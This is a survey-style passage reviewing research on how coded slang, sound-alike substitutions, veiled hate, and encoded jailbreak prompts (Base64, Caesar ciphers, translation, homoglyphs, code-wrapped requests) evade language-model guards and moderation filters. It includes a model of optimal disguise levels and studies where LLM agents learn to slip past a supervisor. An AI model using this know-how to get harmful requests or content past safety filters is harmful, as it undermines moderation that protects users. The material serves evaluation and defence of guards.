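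Mehta and Giunchiglia (2025), in *Understanding Gen Alpha's Digital Language*, tested newer slang. They asked 24 users aged 11 to 14, 18 parents, 12 professional moderators and four models of the time about 100 expressions used by children born since 2010. The questions tested whether each group knew an expression's basic meaning, how that meaning changed between settings, and what harm it could cause. The table gives the percentage scores.

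| Task | Users aged 11 to 14 | Parents | Moderators | Claude | GPT-4 | Gemini | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning | 98.0 | 68.0 | 72.0 | 68.1 | 64.2 | 62.4 | 58.3 |
| Context | 96.0 | 42.0 | 45.0 | 56.2 | 52.3 | 48.7 | 42.1 |
| Safety | 92.0 | 35.0 | 38.0 | 42.3 | 38.4 | 36.2 | 32.5 |

The young users' lead comes partly from the scoring method, because Mehta and Giunchiglia scored the models' answers against interpretations that young users had validated. The comparison between the models and the moderators is more useful. The moderators knew slightly more of the basic meanings, while Claude, GPT-4 and Gemini did better on context. The adults and the models all did poorly on safety. If a filter missed one of these expressions, passing the message to an adult moderator might not have helped.

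For the safety score, the models were given an expression alone and had to list its possible harms, so the score doesn't measure how often they would block posts. "Let him cook", for example, can encourage a player or mock one, depending on the exchange. The scores are also dated, since these models are several generations old and current ones may have learned the same slang from newer training data. Firoozfar and colleagues tested more recent models, but only on finding codes, so their results don't show whether explanations have improved.

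A model can detect slang without being able to explain it. Ishita and Mamidi (2025), in *The Evolution of Gen Alpha Slang*, cite an earlier study in which GPT-4 detected slang well but struggled to infer its meaning and paraphrase it. In their own test of translation into Hindi, errors included translating "GOAT" ("greatest of all time") as the animal.

Researchers have also tested language models on dog whistles, which sound harmless to most people but carry a message, often hateful, to an in-group. According to *IYKYK* (2025), a study of models and extremist jargon, Mendelsohn and colleagues built a glossary of 300 dog whistles in 2023 and asked a language model for the hidden meanings. The model did better when the prompt explained what a dog whistle is. These tests don't show whether a guard would block a message containing such a term.

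A second test by Wan and colleagues gives the clearest sign of a difference between large and small models. They asked models to predict a review's star rating from its text. Doing this well requires working out what the reviewer thought, but not explaining the code. They gave each model the coded reviews as written, with the coded words replaced by their meaning, and with the coded words blanked out. The table shows the mean squared error, so lower is better.

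| Model | As written | Decoded | Blanked out |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 0.68 | 0.55 | 0.65 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.73 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 1.16 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.30 | 0.89 | 0.93 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.90 | 1.27 | 1.60 |

The two small models did better with the coded words blanked out than with them left in, so they were probably interpreting them literally. DeepSeek did much worse without those words, which suggests that it had recovered at least part of their meaning. Decoding the words for it did not improve its results. GPT-5-mini and Gemini fell in between.

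This looks like a comprehension gap, but between general models rather than between a guard model and a generator. Part of the difference is unrelated to the codes, because even on the decoded reviews Qwen2.5-7B made larger errors than any of the three larger models made on the coded ones.

### Judging disguised abuse

Large models have done badly on abuse that Chinese users disguise by replacing words with similar-sounding characters, letters or digits. For *Lost in Pronunciation*, Guo, He and colleagues (2025) collected 500 comments with such replacements from the platform RedNote. Half were offensive, and the rest were harmless wordplay or typing errors. Three native speakers labelled the comments, and the researchers removed any that were unclear without context.

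GPT-4o caught 43.6% of the 250 offensive comments and Qwen2.5-7B caught 42.0%, a difference of four comments. GPT-4o also raised 15 fewer false alarms. It missed nearly as much of what native speakers understood as the small model did, though the two models may have missed different comments. Within the Qwen family, the 72-billion-parameter version caught more of the offensive comments (58.8%), but it also flagged 15% of the harmless ones, compared with 8% for the smallest version.

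Guo and colleagues also asked the models to reason step by step before answering, which made the results worse. One comment reads literally as "This building is sheltered from the wind" but sounds like "This idiot has gone crazy". GPT-4o, a large model, failed to decode it. Its written reasoning described the literal sentence and said it had found no sound-alike words. A romanised transcription of the comments, which makes the sounds easier to see, raised GPT-4o's share only to 50%.

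An earlier dataset, *ToxiCloakCN* (2024), mechanically substituted homophones or emoji into offensive Chinese text. This significantly reduced detection, although regular users of Chinese social media could still read the text easily. Guo and colleagues argue that such replacements are simpler and more predictable than the ones people invent.

Tests on Korean text show how much a model's performance depends on its training. In *Obfuscation Rules for Detecting and Detoxifying Korean Toxicity*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) studied how Koreans disguise text on sites such as Google Maps and Agoda. They turned the patterns into rules and applied them to 2,294 pairs of toxic and neutral sentences. The rules change sounds, swap in similar-looking symbols, mix scripts, reorder syllables and insert emoji.

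A multilingual classifier trained on the plain Korean sentences scored an F1 of 0.95 on plain text and 0.54 on disguised text. After training on disguised sentences, it scored 0.96 on plain text and 0.90 on disguised text. Some of Lee and colleagues' small classifiers came close to or outperformed GPT-4.1 with five examples in its prompt. The neutral sentences carried the same disguises as the toxic ones, so a classifier could not reach these scores by reacting to odd spelling alone and had to recover some of the content. However, the same rules produced the training and test sentences, so new disguises might be harder.

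Writing out the original sentence was more difficult. Three native speakers restored 500 disguised sentences and scored 82 out of 100 on a measure of how closely the characters matched the original. On the full test set, GPT-4.1 scored 53 with five examples, and the guard-sized Qwen2.5-7B scored 36 even after training on the task. The gap between people and GPT-4.1 was larger than the gap between the two models. The measure penalises correct paraphrases, so the models may have understood more than their scores reflect.

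### Guards on reclaimed slurs and children's messages

Most of these studies used general models or purpose-trained classifiers. *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) tested guard models that developers distribute, using posts that contain reclaimed slurs, which members of a targeted group use among themselves with pride or affection. Anyone can read these words, but the speaker's attitude is hidden. At least five annotators from the targeted communities judged each of the 300 posts.

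The researchers compared Llama Guard 3, ShieldGemma and WildGuard with general models of similar size and found no consistent advantage for either type. Llama Guard 3 and Llama 3.1 nearly tied, and ShieldGemma did better than Gemma 2. WildGuard flagged every reclaimed use as harmful. Always answering "reclaimed" would have been right about 59% of the time, and none of the six models did better.

Many of these errors would not help someone evade a filter, because the guards flagged posts that the annotators considered harmless. Some may reflect policy, since ShieldGemma's hate speech rule explicitly mentions racial slurs. When Chance and Chang added to the rule that reclaimed use is not a violation, ShieldGemma's F1 rose from 0.45 to 0.64, but it also became more lenient towards derogatory posts. They conclude that it had not become better at telling the two apart. However, its average score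 fell about twice as far for reclaimed posts (0.13) as for derogatory ones (0.06), so it may have distinguished them a little.

The comparison also puts the guards at a disadvantage. The annotators had to assume that the author belonged to the group, while Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard received only the post. WildGuard's developers designed it mainly for conversations with chatbots, not for standalone posts. Since each guard was about as large as the model it was paired with, the results offer some evidence about specialised training but none about size.

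A guard can also understand a message but have no suitable label for it. Egal and Taskin (2026), in *Safety Systems Watch What the Model Says, Not What the Child Says*, examined 17 sets of safety categories, including those of Llama Guard, ShieldGemma and WildGuard. They found no category for a child who reveals that someone is hurting them. Llama Guard's list mentions child abuse as something a response must not encourage. Even if a guard flagged the child's message, the system would usually block it, which could make things worse.

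Egal and Taskin wrote five messages based on the ways children are known to disclose abuse, and sent each to six consumer chatbots. When the child in the message reported the abuse of a named friend and asked how to keep it secret, all six chatbots identified the harm. When the child mentioned trouble at home in passing while asking for help with homework, none scored higher than the second-lowest of four levels. Across all 30 exchanges, no chatbot asked the kind of open question that specialists in interviewing children recommend. The replies alone can't show whether the chatbots missed the hint or noticed it but continued with the homework.

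## Experiments that increase the disguise, and text disguised by language models

People who post on a platform choose how heavily to disguise their messages, so tests on their posts can't show how much disguise it takes to make a filter fail, or whether human readers would lose the meaning first. To find out, researchers have to disguise the same message more and more heavily.

For *Algospeak, Hiding in the Open*, Fillies, Robertson and Hancock wrote 20 false statements about COVID-19 and checked that GPT-4o recognised each one as misinformation. GPT-4o also picked out the six words in each statement that mattered most to its verdict. A researcher then altered these words in order of importance to produce five levels of disguise, affecting about 10% to about 50% of the statement. In the emoji version of a statement claiming that a mask starves the wearer's brain of oxygen, emoji first replace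 "brain" and "die", and at the highest level they also replace "oxygen", "mask" and "wear".

The researchers used seven kinds of alteration, which makes 20 × 7 × 5 = 700 items. Two change the spelling, one into something that isn't a word (as in leetspeak) and the other into a different word. The other five are phonetic spellings such as "Kovit" for "Covid", abbreviations, emoji, paraphrases and code words.

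Seven general language models then took two tests. In the detection test, each model judged three times whether a statement contained misinformation, and the majority verdict counted. In the restating test, each model had to write out the original form of each altered word, and the answer counted only if it was at least 95% similar to the original.

### Why too much disguise defeats its purpose

Let d be the level of disguise and U(d) the share of readers who still understand the message. Fillies, Robertson and Hancock model U as a falling S-shaped curve:

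U(d) = 1 / (1 + exp(a(d − b)))

When d = b, the exponential equals 1, so U is 50%. The paper calls this threshold the majority understandable modulation, because beyond it most readers no longer understand the text. The number a sets how steeply understanding falls. The threshold depends on what the writer and readers have in common, so it is higher in a community that already knows the code.

A second curve of the same shape, D(d), gives the share of messages that the filter detects. Someone trying to evade the filter wants readers to understand the message and the filter to miss it, so their best level of disguise is the one that maximizes U(d) × (1 − D(d)).

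In an invented example, both curves have a steepness of 1.5, the readers' threshold is level 4, and the filter's is level 2.

| Level of disguise | Readers who understand, U | Messages the filter misses, 1 − D | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 5% | 5% |
| 1 | 99% | 18% | 18% |
| 2 | 95% | 50% | 48% |
| 3 | 82% | 82% | 67% |
| 4 | 50% | 95% | 48% |
| 5 | 18% | 99% | 18% |

Between levels 3 and 4, the writer gets another 13% of the messages past the filter but loses 32% of the readers. At level 5 almost every message gets through, but hardly anyone understands it, so the writer does no better than at level 1.

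When the curves are equally steep, the best level is halfway between the two thresholds. If the filter improves until its threshold equals the readers' threshold of 4, the writer's best product falls from 67% to 25%. If the filter's threshold rises to 5, the best product falls to about 10%. A filter can therefore make disguise much less useful without reading better than people do. Fillies, Robertson and Hancock write that the best level typically lies just below the readers' threshold. With equally steep curves, that is true only if the filter's threshold is slightly lower than the readers'.

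The product also assumes that the two kinds of failure are unrelated. If most messages that confuse the filter also confuse readers, the writer will do worse than the table suggests. The distance between the thresholds isn't quite the comprehension gap, because decision failures also lower D.

### Which alterations defeated which models

The table gives the estimated threshold for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and two models with 8 billion parameters, which is the level of disguise at which a model's success falls to 50%. Higher is better. A value of 6.0 means that success stayed above 50% throughout the range tested, and 5.1 probably means the same in the detection test.

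| Alteration | Claude detects | Llama 3.1 8B detects | Ministral 8B detects | Claude restates | Llama 3.1 8B restates | Ministral 8B restates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling, not a word | 5.1 | 5.1 | 5.1 | 6.0 | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| Spelling, a different word | 3.3 | 4.9 | 5.1 | 6.0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Phonetic spelling | 5.1 | 5.1 | 5.1 | 6.0 | 4.6 | 3.0 |
| Abbreviation | 4.9 | 4.6 | 5.1 | 4.8 | 1.6 | 0.8 |
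| Emoji | 5.1 | 3.1 | 4.1 | 2.7 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Paraphrase | 3.9 | 5.1 | 5.1 | 1.9 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Code word | 1.7 | 2.7 | 2.6 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.5 |

Non-word misspellings and phonetic spellings hardly reduced detection. GPT-4o-mini flagged more than 80% of the statements with non-word misspellings even at level 5, but missed 80% of those with code words at level 4. The researchers say the misspellings had little effect because substitutions such as "@" for "a" follow well-known rules.

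The results for model size are less consistent. The two 8-billion-parameter models were worse than Claude at restating statements disguised in several ways, and the difference was large for spellings and abbreviations. But they were no worse at detecting statements with code words. It took about 2.6 or 2.7 code words to get half the statements past them and only 1.7 to get half past Claude. It also took more paraphrasing, or more misspellings that form a different word, to get statements past the small models. Emoji were the only disguise that both small models detected clearly less well than Claude.

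The small models may have called more statements misinformation regardless of their content. Fillies, Robertson and Hancock didn't test any true statements in disguise, so the false-positive rate is unknown. The unaltered words may also have been enough to identify the false statements. For example, a model can recognise a familiar falsehood from "mask" and "oxygen" without decoding the word that was replaced. This would explain why all seven models kept detecting statements with code words after they could no longer restate the words. The researchers suggest that models can flag an odd pattern without recovering its meaning.

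The restating test was also strict, because a model that understood a paraphrase still failed if it answered with a synonym of the original word. This may be why even GPT-4o's threshold for paraphrases was below 1.

No human readers took part, so the experiment doesn't measure U for the people an evader wants to reach. None of the seven models is a dedicated guard. The 20 base statements all concern one subject. GPT-4o chose the words to alter, so the disguise probably suits GPT-4o's weaknesses better than those of the other models.

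The numbers also show signs of error. For five of the seven kinds of alteration, Ministral 8B and a Qwen model four times its size have restating thresholds that agree to four decimal places. This is very unlikely for two different models, so one of the two sets may be wrong. GPT-4o-mini's code-word threshold is 2.71 in its detailed results but 3.70 in the comparison of all seven models. This discrepancy is about as large as the difference between Claude and the small models, so the ranking of the models deserves little weight. The contrast between code words and non-word spellings is more reliable because it appears in all seven models.

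### Veiled hostility, with people as a check

In *SoftHateBench*, Su, Inkpen and Japkowicz (2026) increased the disguise in a different way and tested whether people could still recognise the hate. They used DeepSeek-V3.1 to write three versions of each of 4,745 hateful comments. The first presents a reasonable-sounding argument about a shared value, such as public safety, and leaves the reader to draw the hostile conclusion. The second also replaces the name of the targeted group with a coded reference. The third is a social media post made up of hints and disclaimers that never names the group.

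Three trained annotators read 500 examples of each version. The first row of the table shows the share of examples from which a majority of them could infer a hostile view, and the other rows show the share of texts each model flagged as hateful.

| Reader or model | Original comment | Argument | Coded group name | Hints and disclaimers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | not tested | 85.0% | 76.0% | 64.0% |
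| GPT-5-mini | 91.6% | 70.4% | 49.4% | 49.8% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 78.7% | 48.9% | 28.6% | 10.7% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 97.4% | 73.5% | 56.8% | 42.0% |
| Qwen3 4B | 93.5% | 72.8% | 53.9% | 23.0% |
| Qwen3Guard 4B | 57.9% | 27.7% | 70.8% | 42.1% |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 82.2% | 61.1% | 37.0% | 10.7% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 71.2% | 16.5% | 5.2% | 0.6% |
| Average of all 12 models | 76.8% | 43.5% | 32.9% | 21.2% |

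Detection fell much faster than human understanding, but an evader would have gained almost nothing from the heavier disguise. Multiplying the share of texts that people understood by the average share that models missed gives 48%, 51% and 50% for the three versions. The second and third versions got past more models, but people understood fewer of the texts, which roughly cancelled the gain. These annotators were looking for hostility, so ordinary readers would probably have missed more of it.

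Size alone doesn't explain how the models ranked. Gemma 3 with 4 billion parameters flagged far more of the disguised texts than GPT-OSS with 20 billion, and about as many as GPT-5-mini. The smallest guard, Llama Guard 3 1B, did worst in the table on all three disguised versions. But the comparison between guards and general models isn't entirely fair, because the general models received a prompt about moderation and the guards applied their own rules.

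Qwen3Guard gave the oddest result, flagging more texts with coded group names than openly hateful comments. It may have learned to recognise such references or reacted to the unusual phrasing. Su and colleagues did not measure false positives, so there is no way to tell which.

Su and colleagues tested why models missed the texts. Qwen3 4B flagged 23.0% when given only the hints and disclaimers, and 92.4% when the prompt also supplied the unstated step in the argument, for example that the group harms the community. They conclude that the models can recognise hate but fail to infer the unstated step.

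That would be a decoding failure, which is plausible. However, the added step is an openly hostile claim, and the model may have flagged that sentence alone. It may also have made the inference in the first test and found the text acceptable. Su and colleagues describe these texts as policy-compliant, and they used a safety filter to exclude texts that openly broke the rules. A guard that passes such a text may be applying its developer's policy correctly.

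### Models that invent the disguise themselves

*Language Evolution for Evading Social Media Regulation via LLM-based Multi-agent Simulation* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2024) let language models decide how to disguise the text, which researchers had decided in the previous experiments. GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 played social media users who had to exchange information about a forbidden subject. A supervisor, made up of a keyword filter and GPT-3.5, flagged violations and gave reasons. The simulated users used this feedback to change their wording in later rounds.

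In the simplest game, each player had to convey a number between 1 and 100 without mentioning numbers. A player with the number 58 talked about a perfectly balanced seesaw, which suggests a number near the middle. The other player's number, 32, was harder to hint at, and the guesses were less accurate. In the second game, about illegal pet sales, a buyer described a parrot as a colourful canvas that produced pleasant music. The third game was a forum discussion about releasing treated nuclear wastewater into the sea.

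Cai and colleagues measured how long the players could talk before the supervisor stopped them and how accurately they passed on the information. Both improved over the rounds, and GPT-4 adapted faster than GPT-3.5. In the number game, GPT-4's conversations were as long by the 7th round as GPT-3.5's were by the 17th. In the forum, the players had to get ten replies past the supervisor. After ten rounds of adaptation, this took GPT-4 about 12 attempts on average and GPT-3.5 about 27.

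No independent readers checked whether people would have understood these conversations. In the first two games, the researchers interviewed the players, which were copies of the same model and might pick up hints a person would miss. In the forum game, GPT-4 and several of the researchers judged which position each player had taken.

In a follow-up, *Simulation of Language Evolution under Regulated Social Media Platforms*, Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2025) added human reviewers and used GPT-4o-mini as the supervisor. Each trial had 50 rounds of up to five turns, for a maximum of 250 turns. In the pet trade scenario, GPT-4o completed 136 turns on average and GPT-4o-mini 74, while two other models completed fewer. In a game about four-digit passwords, GPT-4o's lead was much smaller (84 turns against 76), and the players conveyed few of the digits correctly.

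Forty people each rated ten of GPT-4o's successful conversations. Average ratings were about 3.4 or higher out of 5 on most measures, including how easily the reviewers grasped the hidden meaning. On that measure, a 3 means some of the meaning is apparent but understanding it fully takes effort. The reviewers didn't have to name the animal or the password, so the ratings don't show how often they would have been right. They also knew the conversations came from a moderated setting, which probably made them look for hidden meanings.

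Cai and colleagues acknowledge that the players rarely invented true code words. The players mostly relied on analogies and allusions, which a stranger can work out but which can sound forced. The researchers ran no significance tests. Every model faced the same supervisor, so the results compare writers of coded language but don't show whether a larger supervisor would have caught more.

A later test, *EvoHarmBench* (Jian, Cui and colleagues, 2026), did compare small and large moderation models. In it, 91.2% of model-rewritten harmful posts got past the small models while remaining readable, compared with 80.3% for leading large models. Training the small models on real moderation data helped little.

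For now, the models best able to disguise hate speech may often be the least likely to write it. *HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs* (Becker, Jongen and colleagues, 2026) repeated an earlier study of hate speech written by language models. It gave nine models the same requests, two-thirds of them worded to get round the models' refusals. GPT-4, GPT-5-nano and GPT-OSS produced no hateful text, although GPT-4 had produced 312 examples in the original study. Mistral's 7-billion-parameter model produced the most, in 1,253 of 1,836 replies.

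Becker and colleagues also found that nine detectors had lower F1 scores on text from GPT-4 (0.57 to 0.75) than on text from GPT-3.5 (0.81 to 0.94). Much of this difference could come from the proportion of text that was hateful, which also affects F1. In the original data, 72% of GPT-3.5's usable replies were hateful, compared with 30% of GPT-4's. A detector that caught 90% of the hateful replies and wrongly flagged 20% of the others would score 0.91 on the first set and 0.76 on the second, even if the hate speech in both was equally easy to recognise.

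### Implicit toxicity and retrained classifiers

Wen, Ke and colleagues (2023) give stronger evidence that models can write toxic text that classifiers miss, in *Unveiling the Implicit Toxicity in Large Language Models*. They asked GPT-3.5 for replies that were toxic without using openly toxic words. Human annotators agreed that 57% of the replies were toxic. Five classifiers missed between 58% and 97% of those toxic replies. Google's Perspective API was among the worst, and Davinci003, a large general model from OpenAI, did best.

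Size made little difference among the classifiers. A model with 125 million parameters, trained on toxic conversations with chatbots, missed 64% of the replies, while the much larger Davinci003 missed 58%. On the older conversations, which came from the same collection as the small model's training data, each missed only about a quarter.

The size of the model that wrote the text mattered more. Wen and colleagues trained models with 1.3 to 13 billion parameters to write implicitly toxic replies, and classifiers missed more of the larger models' replies. In a small sample, the largest model used an average of 1.4 devices such as sarcasm and euphemism per reply, compared with 0.9 for the smallest. If this pattern continues in larger models, a classifier that doesn't improve will miss more as generators get better.

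But a classifier can improve without getting bigger. Wen and colleagues trained another 125-million-parameter model on the older conversations plus 4,000 toxic replies written by language models and labelled by people. The table shows the share of toxic replies that the original and retrained classifiers caught.

| Source of the toxic replies | Original classifier | Retrained classifier |
|---|---|---|
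| Older chatbot conversations | 75.2% | 78.2% |
| GPT-3.5 | 35.9% | 82.3% |
| Specially trained 13-billion-parameter model | 9.8% | 78.7% |

The small classifier had therefore been limited more by a lack of training examples than by its capacity. The improvement also carried over to some text from a model whose replies weren't in the training data. When Wen and colleagues left out the training examples from the 13-billion-parameter model, the classifier still caught 71.6% of that model's toxic replies. The two models weren't very different, however, since the 13-billion-parameter model had first been trained on GPT-3.5's replies.

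Wen and colleagues report only how many toxic replies the classifier caught. The 4,000 new examples were all toxic, so the classifier may have partly learned to treat these models' style as a sign of toxicity. If so, it would also flag their harmless replies. The researchers could have checked this by running the classifier on the 43% of GPT-3.5's replies that the annotators did not find toxic.

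## Encoded prompts against guards and whole systems

A chatbot prompt can be disguised much more heavily than a social media post meant for human readers, because only the generator has to understand it.

### Four steps to a harmful answer

An encoded request leads to harm only if the input guard lets it through, the generator decodes it and answers instead of refusing, and the output guard lets the answer through. A guard that misses an encoded prompt has failed at its task, but the miss does no harm if the generator can't decode the prompt either. Similarly, an encoding method that works on a generator tested alone may fail against a product with filters.

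*Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026) tested an input filter called Jev on harmful prompts in plain words. A generator answered 527 of 720 prompts (73.2%) without the filter and 17 (2.4%) with it. Jev also blocked 24 prompts from a set that sounds dangerous but is harmless, while the generator itself refused only three more.

One version of the system checked the generator's answer only when Jev had given the prompt a middling score. This has the same weakness as a cascade, because if Jev couldn't read an encoded prompt and scored it low, the system wouldn't check the answer.

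### Ten transformations of 1,879 prompts

In *DecipherGuard*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025) tested guards for a toll-road company whose customer assistant runs on a language model. They applied ten published methods of bypassing safeguards to each of 1,879 harmful prompts from four public collections, producing 18,790 altered prompts.

Five of the methods put the request inside a fixed template, such as a role-play, and two present it as a programming task. The other three change the text of the request itself. Base64, a standard encoding, turns it into letters, digits and a few symbols, and a Caesar cipher moves every letter the same number of places along the alphabet. The third method translates the request into Zulu, which isn't a code but may cause similar trouble for a guard trained mainly on English.

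The 8-billion-parameter version of Llama Guard 3 blocked 81.64% of the original prompts and 57.48% of the altered ones. The block rate of OpenAI's moderation service fell further, from 76.64% to 39.19%. The table shows Llama Guard's block rates before and after Yang and colleagues modified the model.

| Altered prompts | Llama Guard 3 | With decoding layer and retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Base64 | 2.55% | 98.74% |
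| Caesar cipher | 4.84% | 84.91% |
| Zulu | 32.73% | 76.33% |
| All ten methods | 57.48% | 94.05% |

These figures imply that the original guard still blocked about 76% of the prompts altered by the other seven methods, only five or six percentage points below its rate on plain requests. The three methods that change the text account for about 85% of the total fall.

The modified system runs each prompt through ordinary software before the guard sees it. This software decodes Base64, sends Zulu to a translation service, and tries every Caesar shift until a language detector recognises English. The guard was also lightly retrained on 940 of the altered prompts, which took less than an hour and added about 4 million adjustable parameters to its 8 billion.

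Yang and colleagues then ran an ablation, testing each addition separately. The unmodified guard blocked 57.65% of the altered prompts in this test. Decoding alone raised that to 76.23%, retraining alone to 92.31%, and the two together to 94.05%.

They conclude that retraining is the more important part. It did add more to the total, but the decoding layer could help with only three of the ten methods. The layer raised the total by 18.6 points, and bringing all three methods up to the guard's rate on plain text would have raised it by about 20.5. If the layer didn't affect the other prompts, it increased the share of encoded and translated prompts that the guard blocked from about 13% to about 75%.

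This is good evidence that the guard failed because it couldn't decode the prompts. The layer changes the text the guard receives but not the guard's parameters or rules. With the layer, the guard usually reached the right verdict, so its rules were adequate for these requests.

This isn't proof, though, because a guard that had recovered the meaning but had learned to apply its rules only to plain text would improve in the same way. For Base64, there is a second reason to suspect a decoding failure. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) reports that Llama 3.1 8B, the general model Llama Guard 3 is built on, can't decode Base64, and training on safety verdicts is unlikely to have taught the guard to do it.

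The result for retraining alone is harder to interpret. Even if the retrained guard blocked every prompt from the other seven methods, it must have blocked at least 74% of the encoded and translated ones to reach 92.31%. It had seen only about 94 training examples of each method. An 8-billion-parameter model is unlikely to have learned to read both Base64 and Caesar ciphers from so few, especially as it was trained only to answer "unsafe". More likely, it learned to give that answer to text of this kind.

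All the retraining examples were harmful, and the 2,000 harmless prompts in the test were ordinary instructions in plain text. The retrained guard appears to have wrongly flagged only about 1% of those prompts, judging by the combined score that Yang and colleagues report. But the test didn't measure how often the guard would block harmless text in Base64, which programmers use routinely. The decoding layer, by contrast, can distinguish harmful from harmless messages, but it handles only the codes its developers expected.

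The layer added 37.7 milliseconds to a check that took 333. Trying Caesar shifts took nearly all of this time, while Base64 took 0.2 milliseconds. These are median times, and only about one prompt in twelve was in Zulu, so they probably don't include the time needed for translation.

### Blocking the code or the content

In *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested whether generators react to the content of an encoded request or only to its appearance. They gave 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones on the same themes to four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and counted how many each model refused.

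The models received the requests in plain text and in homoglyphs, characters that look like ordinary letters but have different computer codes. The researchers told the models about the encoding in an instruction that accompanied the encoded requests. In a separate run, they put plain text inside the same instruction. The table shows the percentage of requests the models refused.

| Model | Harmful, plain | Harmless, plain | Harmful, encoded | Harmless, encoded | Harmless, plain text with the instruction |
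|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 92 | 10 | 99 | 99 | 83 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 92 | 11 | 91 | 30 | 12 |
| Tülu 3 8B | 95 | 16 | 93 | 48 | 46 |
| Mistral 7B | 38 | 1 | 91 | 63 | 12 |

Llama refused harmless encoded requests just as often as harmful ones. This was mostly due to the accompanying instruction, since Llama also refused 83% of harmless requests when the instruction came with unencoded text. Qwen hardly reacted to the instruction but refused more harmless requests once the letters were changed. A test with only harmful requests would have made all four models look safe and almost equally good.

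When the researchers tested reading separately, all four models decoded between 88% and 98% of the homoglyph text, so these were not decoding failures. Llama could read the requests but still failed to treat harmful and harmless ones differently. With a second encoding, a bold mathematical alphabet, it refused 59% of the harmful requests and 41% of the harmless ones, so the problem depends on the encoding.

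A test without harmless requests can also hide an improvement. Between the first and last released stages of Tülu's training, the share of harmless encoded requests the model refused fell from 79% to 48%, while the share of harmful ones it refused fell only from 99% to 94%. With only the harmful requests, the training would seem to have achieved nothing or made the model slightly less safe.

The same omission affects most tests of guards with encoded prompts, including the ones by Yang and colleagues.

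### Filters at both ends

In *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters*, Xin, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whole systems by applying ten published methods of getting round safeguards to 417 harmful prompts and sending the results to seven generators. Six detectors checked the prompts, and five of them also checked the replies. A harmful prompt counted as passing only if the detector flagged neither the prompt nor, where it checked replies, the reply.

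Xin and colleagues conclude that at least one filter can detect nearly every method. This conclusion is weak because one of the six filters, Meta's Prompt Guard, also flagged every harmless prompt in the study. The results for individual filters are more informative.

Most of the ten methods use role-play, rewording or gradual persuasion. One is closer to coded language because it hides an encoded request in a programming task that also contains the means of decoding it. Without a filter, OpenAI's GPT-4o gave a harmful answer to 71% of these code-wrapped prompts. The table shows the detectors' results with GPT-4o as the generator. The first two columns cover plainly worded prompts, including 417 harmless ones on the same topics.

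| Detector | Harmful plain prompts flagged | Harmless plain prompts flagged | Code-wrapped prompts flagged | Replies flagged | Missed at both points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI moderation service | 77% | 5% | 10% | 59% | 41% |
| Llama Guard | 96% | 6% | 39% | 85% | 13% |
| Prompt Guard | 100% | 100% | 100% | 38% | 0% |
| InjecGuard | 47% | 6% | 100% | 51% | 0% |
| GradSafe | 97% | 12% | 0% | not possible | 100% |
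| o3 | 99% | 14% | 97% | 95% | 2% |

The last of these, OpenAI's o3, is a large general model that reasons in writing before it answers. Llama Guard flagged nearly as many plain prompts as o3 but less than half as many code-wrapped ones. GradSafe, which looks for signs of danger in the internal calculations of a small Llama 2 model, had a detection rate that fell from 97% on plain prompts to zero on code-wrapped ones. We would expect these results if the larger model can decode the request and the smaller ones can't.

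However, o3 may have flagged many of these prompts because an encoded request inside a programming task looks suspicious. InjecGuard, a lightweight detector of attempts to manipulate a chatbot, missed more than half of the plain harmful prompts but flagged every code-wrapped one, so it must have reacted to the wrapping. Xin and colleagues wrapped no harmless requests in code, so their false-positive rates can't show whether o3 also reacted to the wrapping. o3 also differs from Llama Guard in more than size, since it could work through the decoding step by step before giving a verdict.

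Some figures for other generators look like copying errors. For example, several detection rates for replies from Mistral and Qwen are identical to two decimal places. But the results with GPT-4 Turbo are close to those with GPT-4o, which makes the comparison between o3 and Llama Guard more credible.

Llama Guard flagged 39% of the code-wrapped prompts but 85% of GPT-4o's replies to them, presumably because the replies were easier to read. Overall, 13% of the requests got past both checks. If the misses were unrelated, that figure would be about 9%, so requests that got past the first check were somewhat more likely to get past the second. With GPT-4 Turbo, 21% got past both checks, compared with the 14% expected if the misses were unrelated. Multiplying the two miss rates would therefore make the system look safer than it was.

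The 13% also includes prompts that GPT-4o refused or misunderstood, so the share of users who would have received a harmful answer is lower.

Using o3 for every check would be slow and expensive. It took 7.22 seconds and cost about one cent per conversation, while Llama Guard took 0.028 seconds. The o3 model also flagged 14% of harmless prompts, more than twice Llama Guard's rate.

*TRACE* reports less encouraging results for output guards. It tested 18 guards on prompts, on the generators' written reasoning and on the final replies. On replies to prompts encoded with methods such as Base64 and Caesar ciphers, Llama Guard 3 8B had an F1 score of 2.9 out of 100, compared with 66 on all replies in the test. No guard scored above 43 on replies to encoded prompts.

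One likely reason is that both generators were much smaller than GPT-4o; the larger had about 8 billion parameters. They may often have failed to decode the request and written something confused that is hard to classify. The guards also received the encoded prompt along with the reply, which may have made them less accurate. When a guard can't decode the prompt, checking the output helps only if the generator's reply makes the subject clear.

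### Whether smaller guards do worse

*TRACE* also compares guards of different sizes from the same developer. The table gives F1 scores for classifying prompts.

| Guard | Parameters | All prompts | Encoded prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard | 0.6 billion | 85.5 | 2.4 |
| Qwen3Guard | 4 billion | 88.3 | 24.8 |
| Qwen3Guard | 8 billion | 88.4 | 43.5 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 1 billion | 48.4 | 37.1 |
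| Llama Guard 3 | 8 billion | 73.1 | 55.0 |
| PolyGuard | 0.5 billion | 83.5 | 2.3 |
| PolyGuard | 8 billion | 91.2 | 4.6 |
| YuFeng-XGuard | 0.6 billion | 88.2 | 46.0 |
| YuFeng-XGuard | 8 billion | 88.3 | 48.4 |
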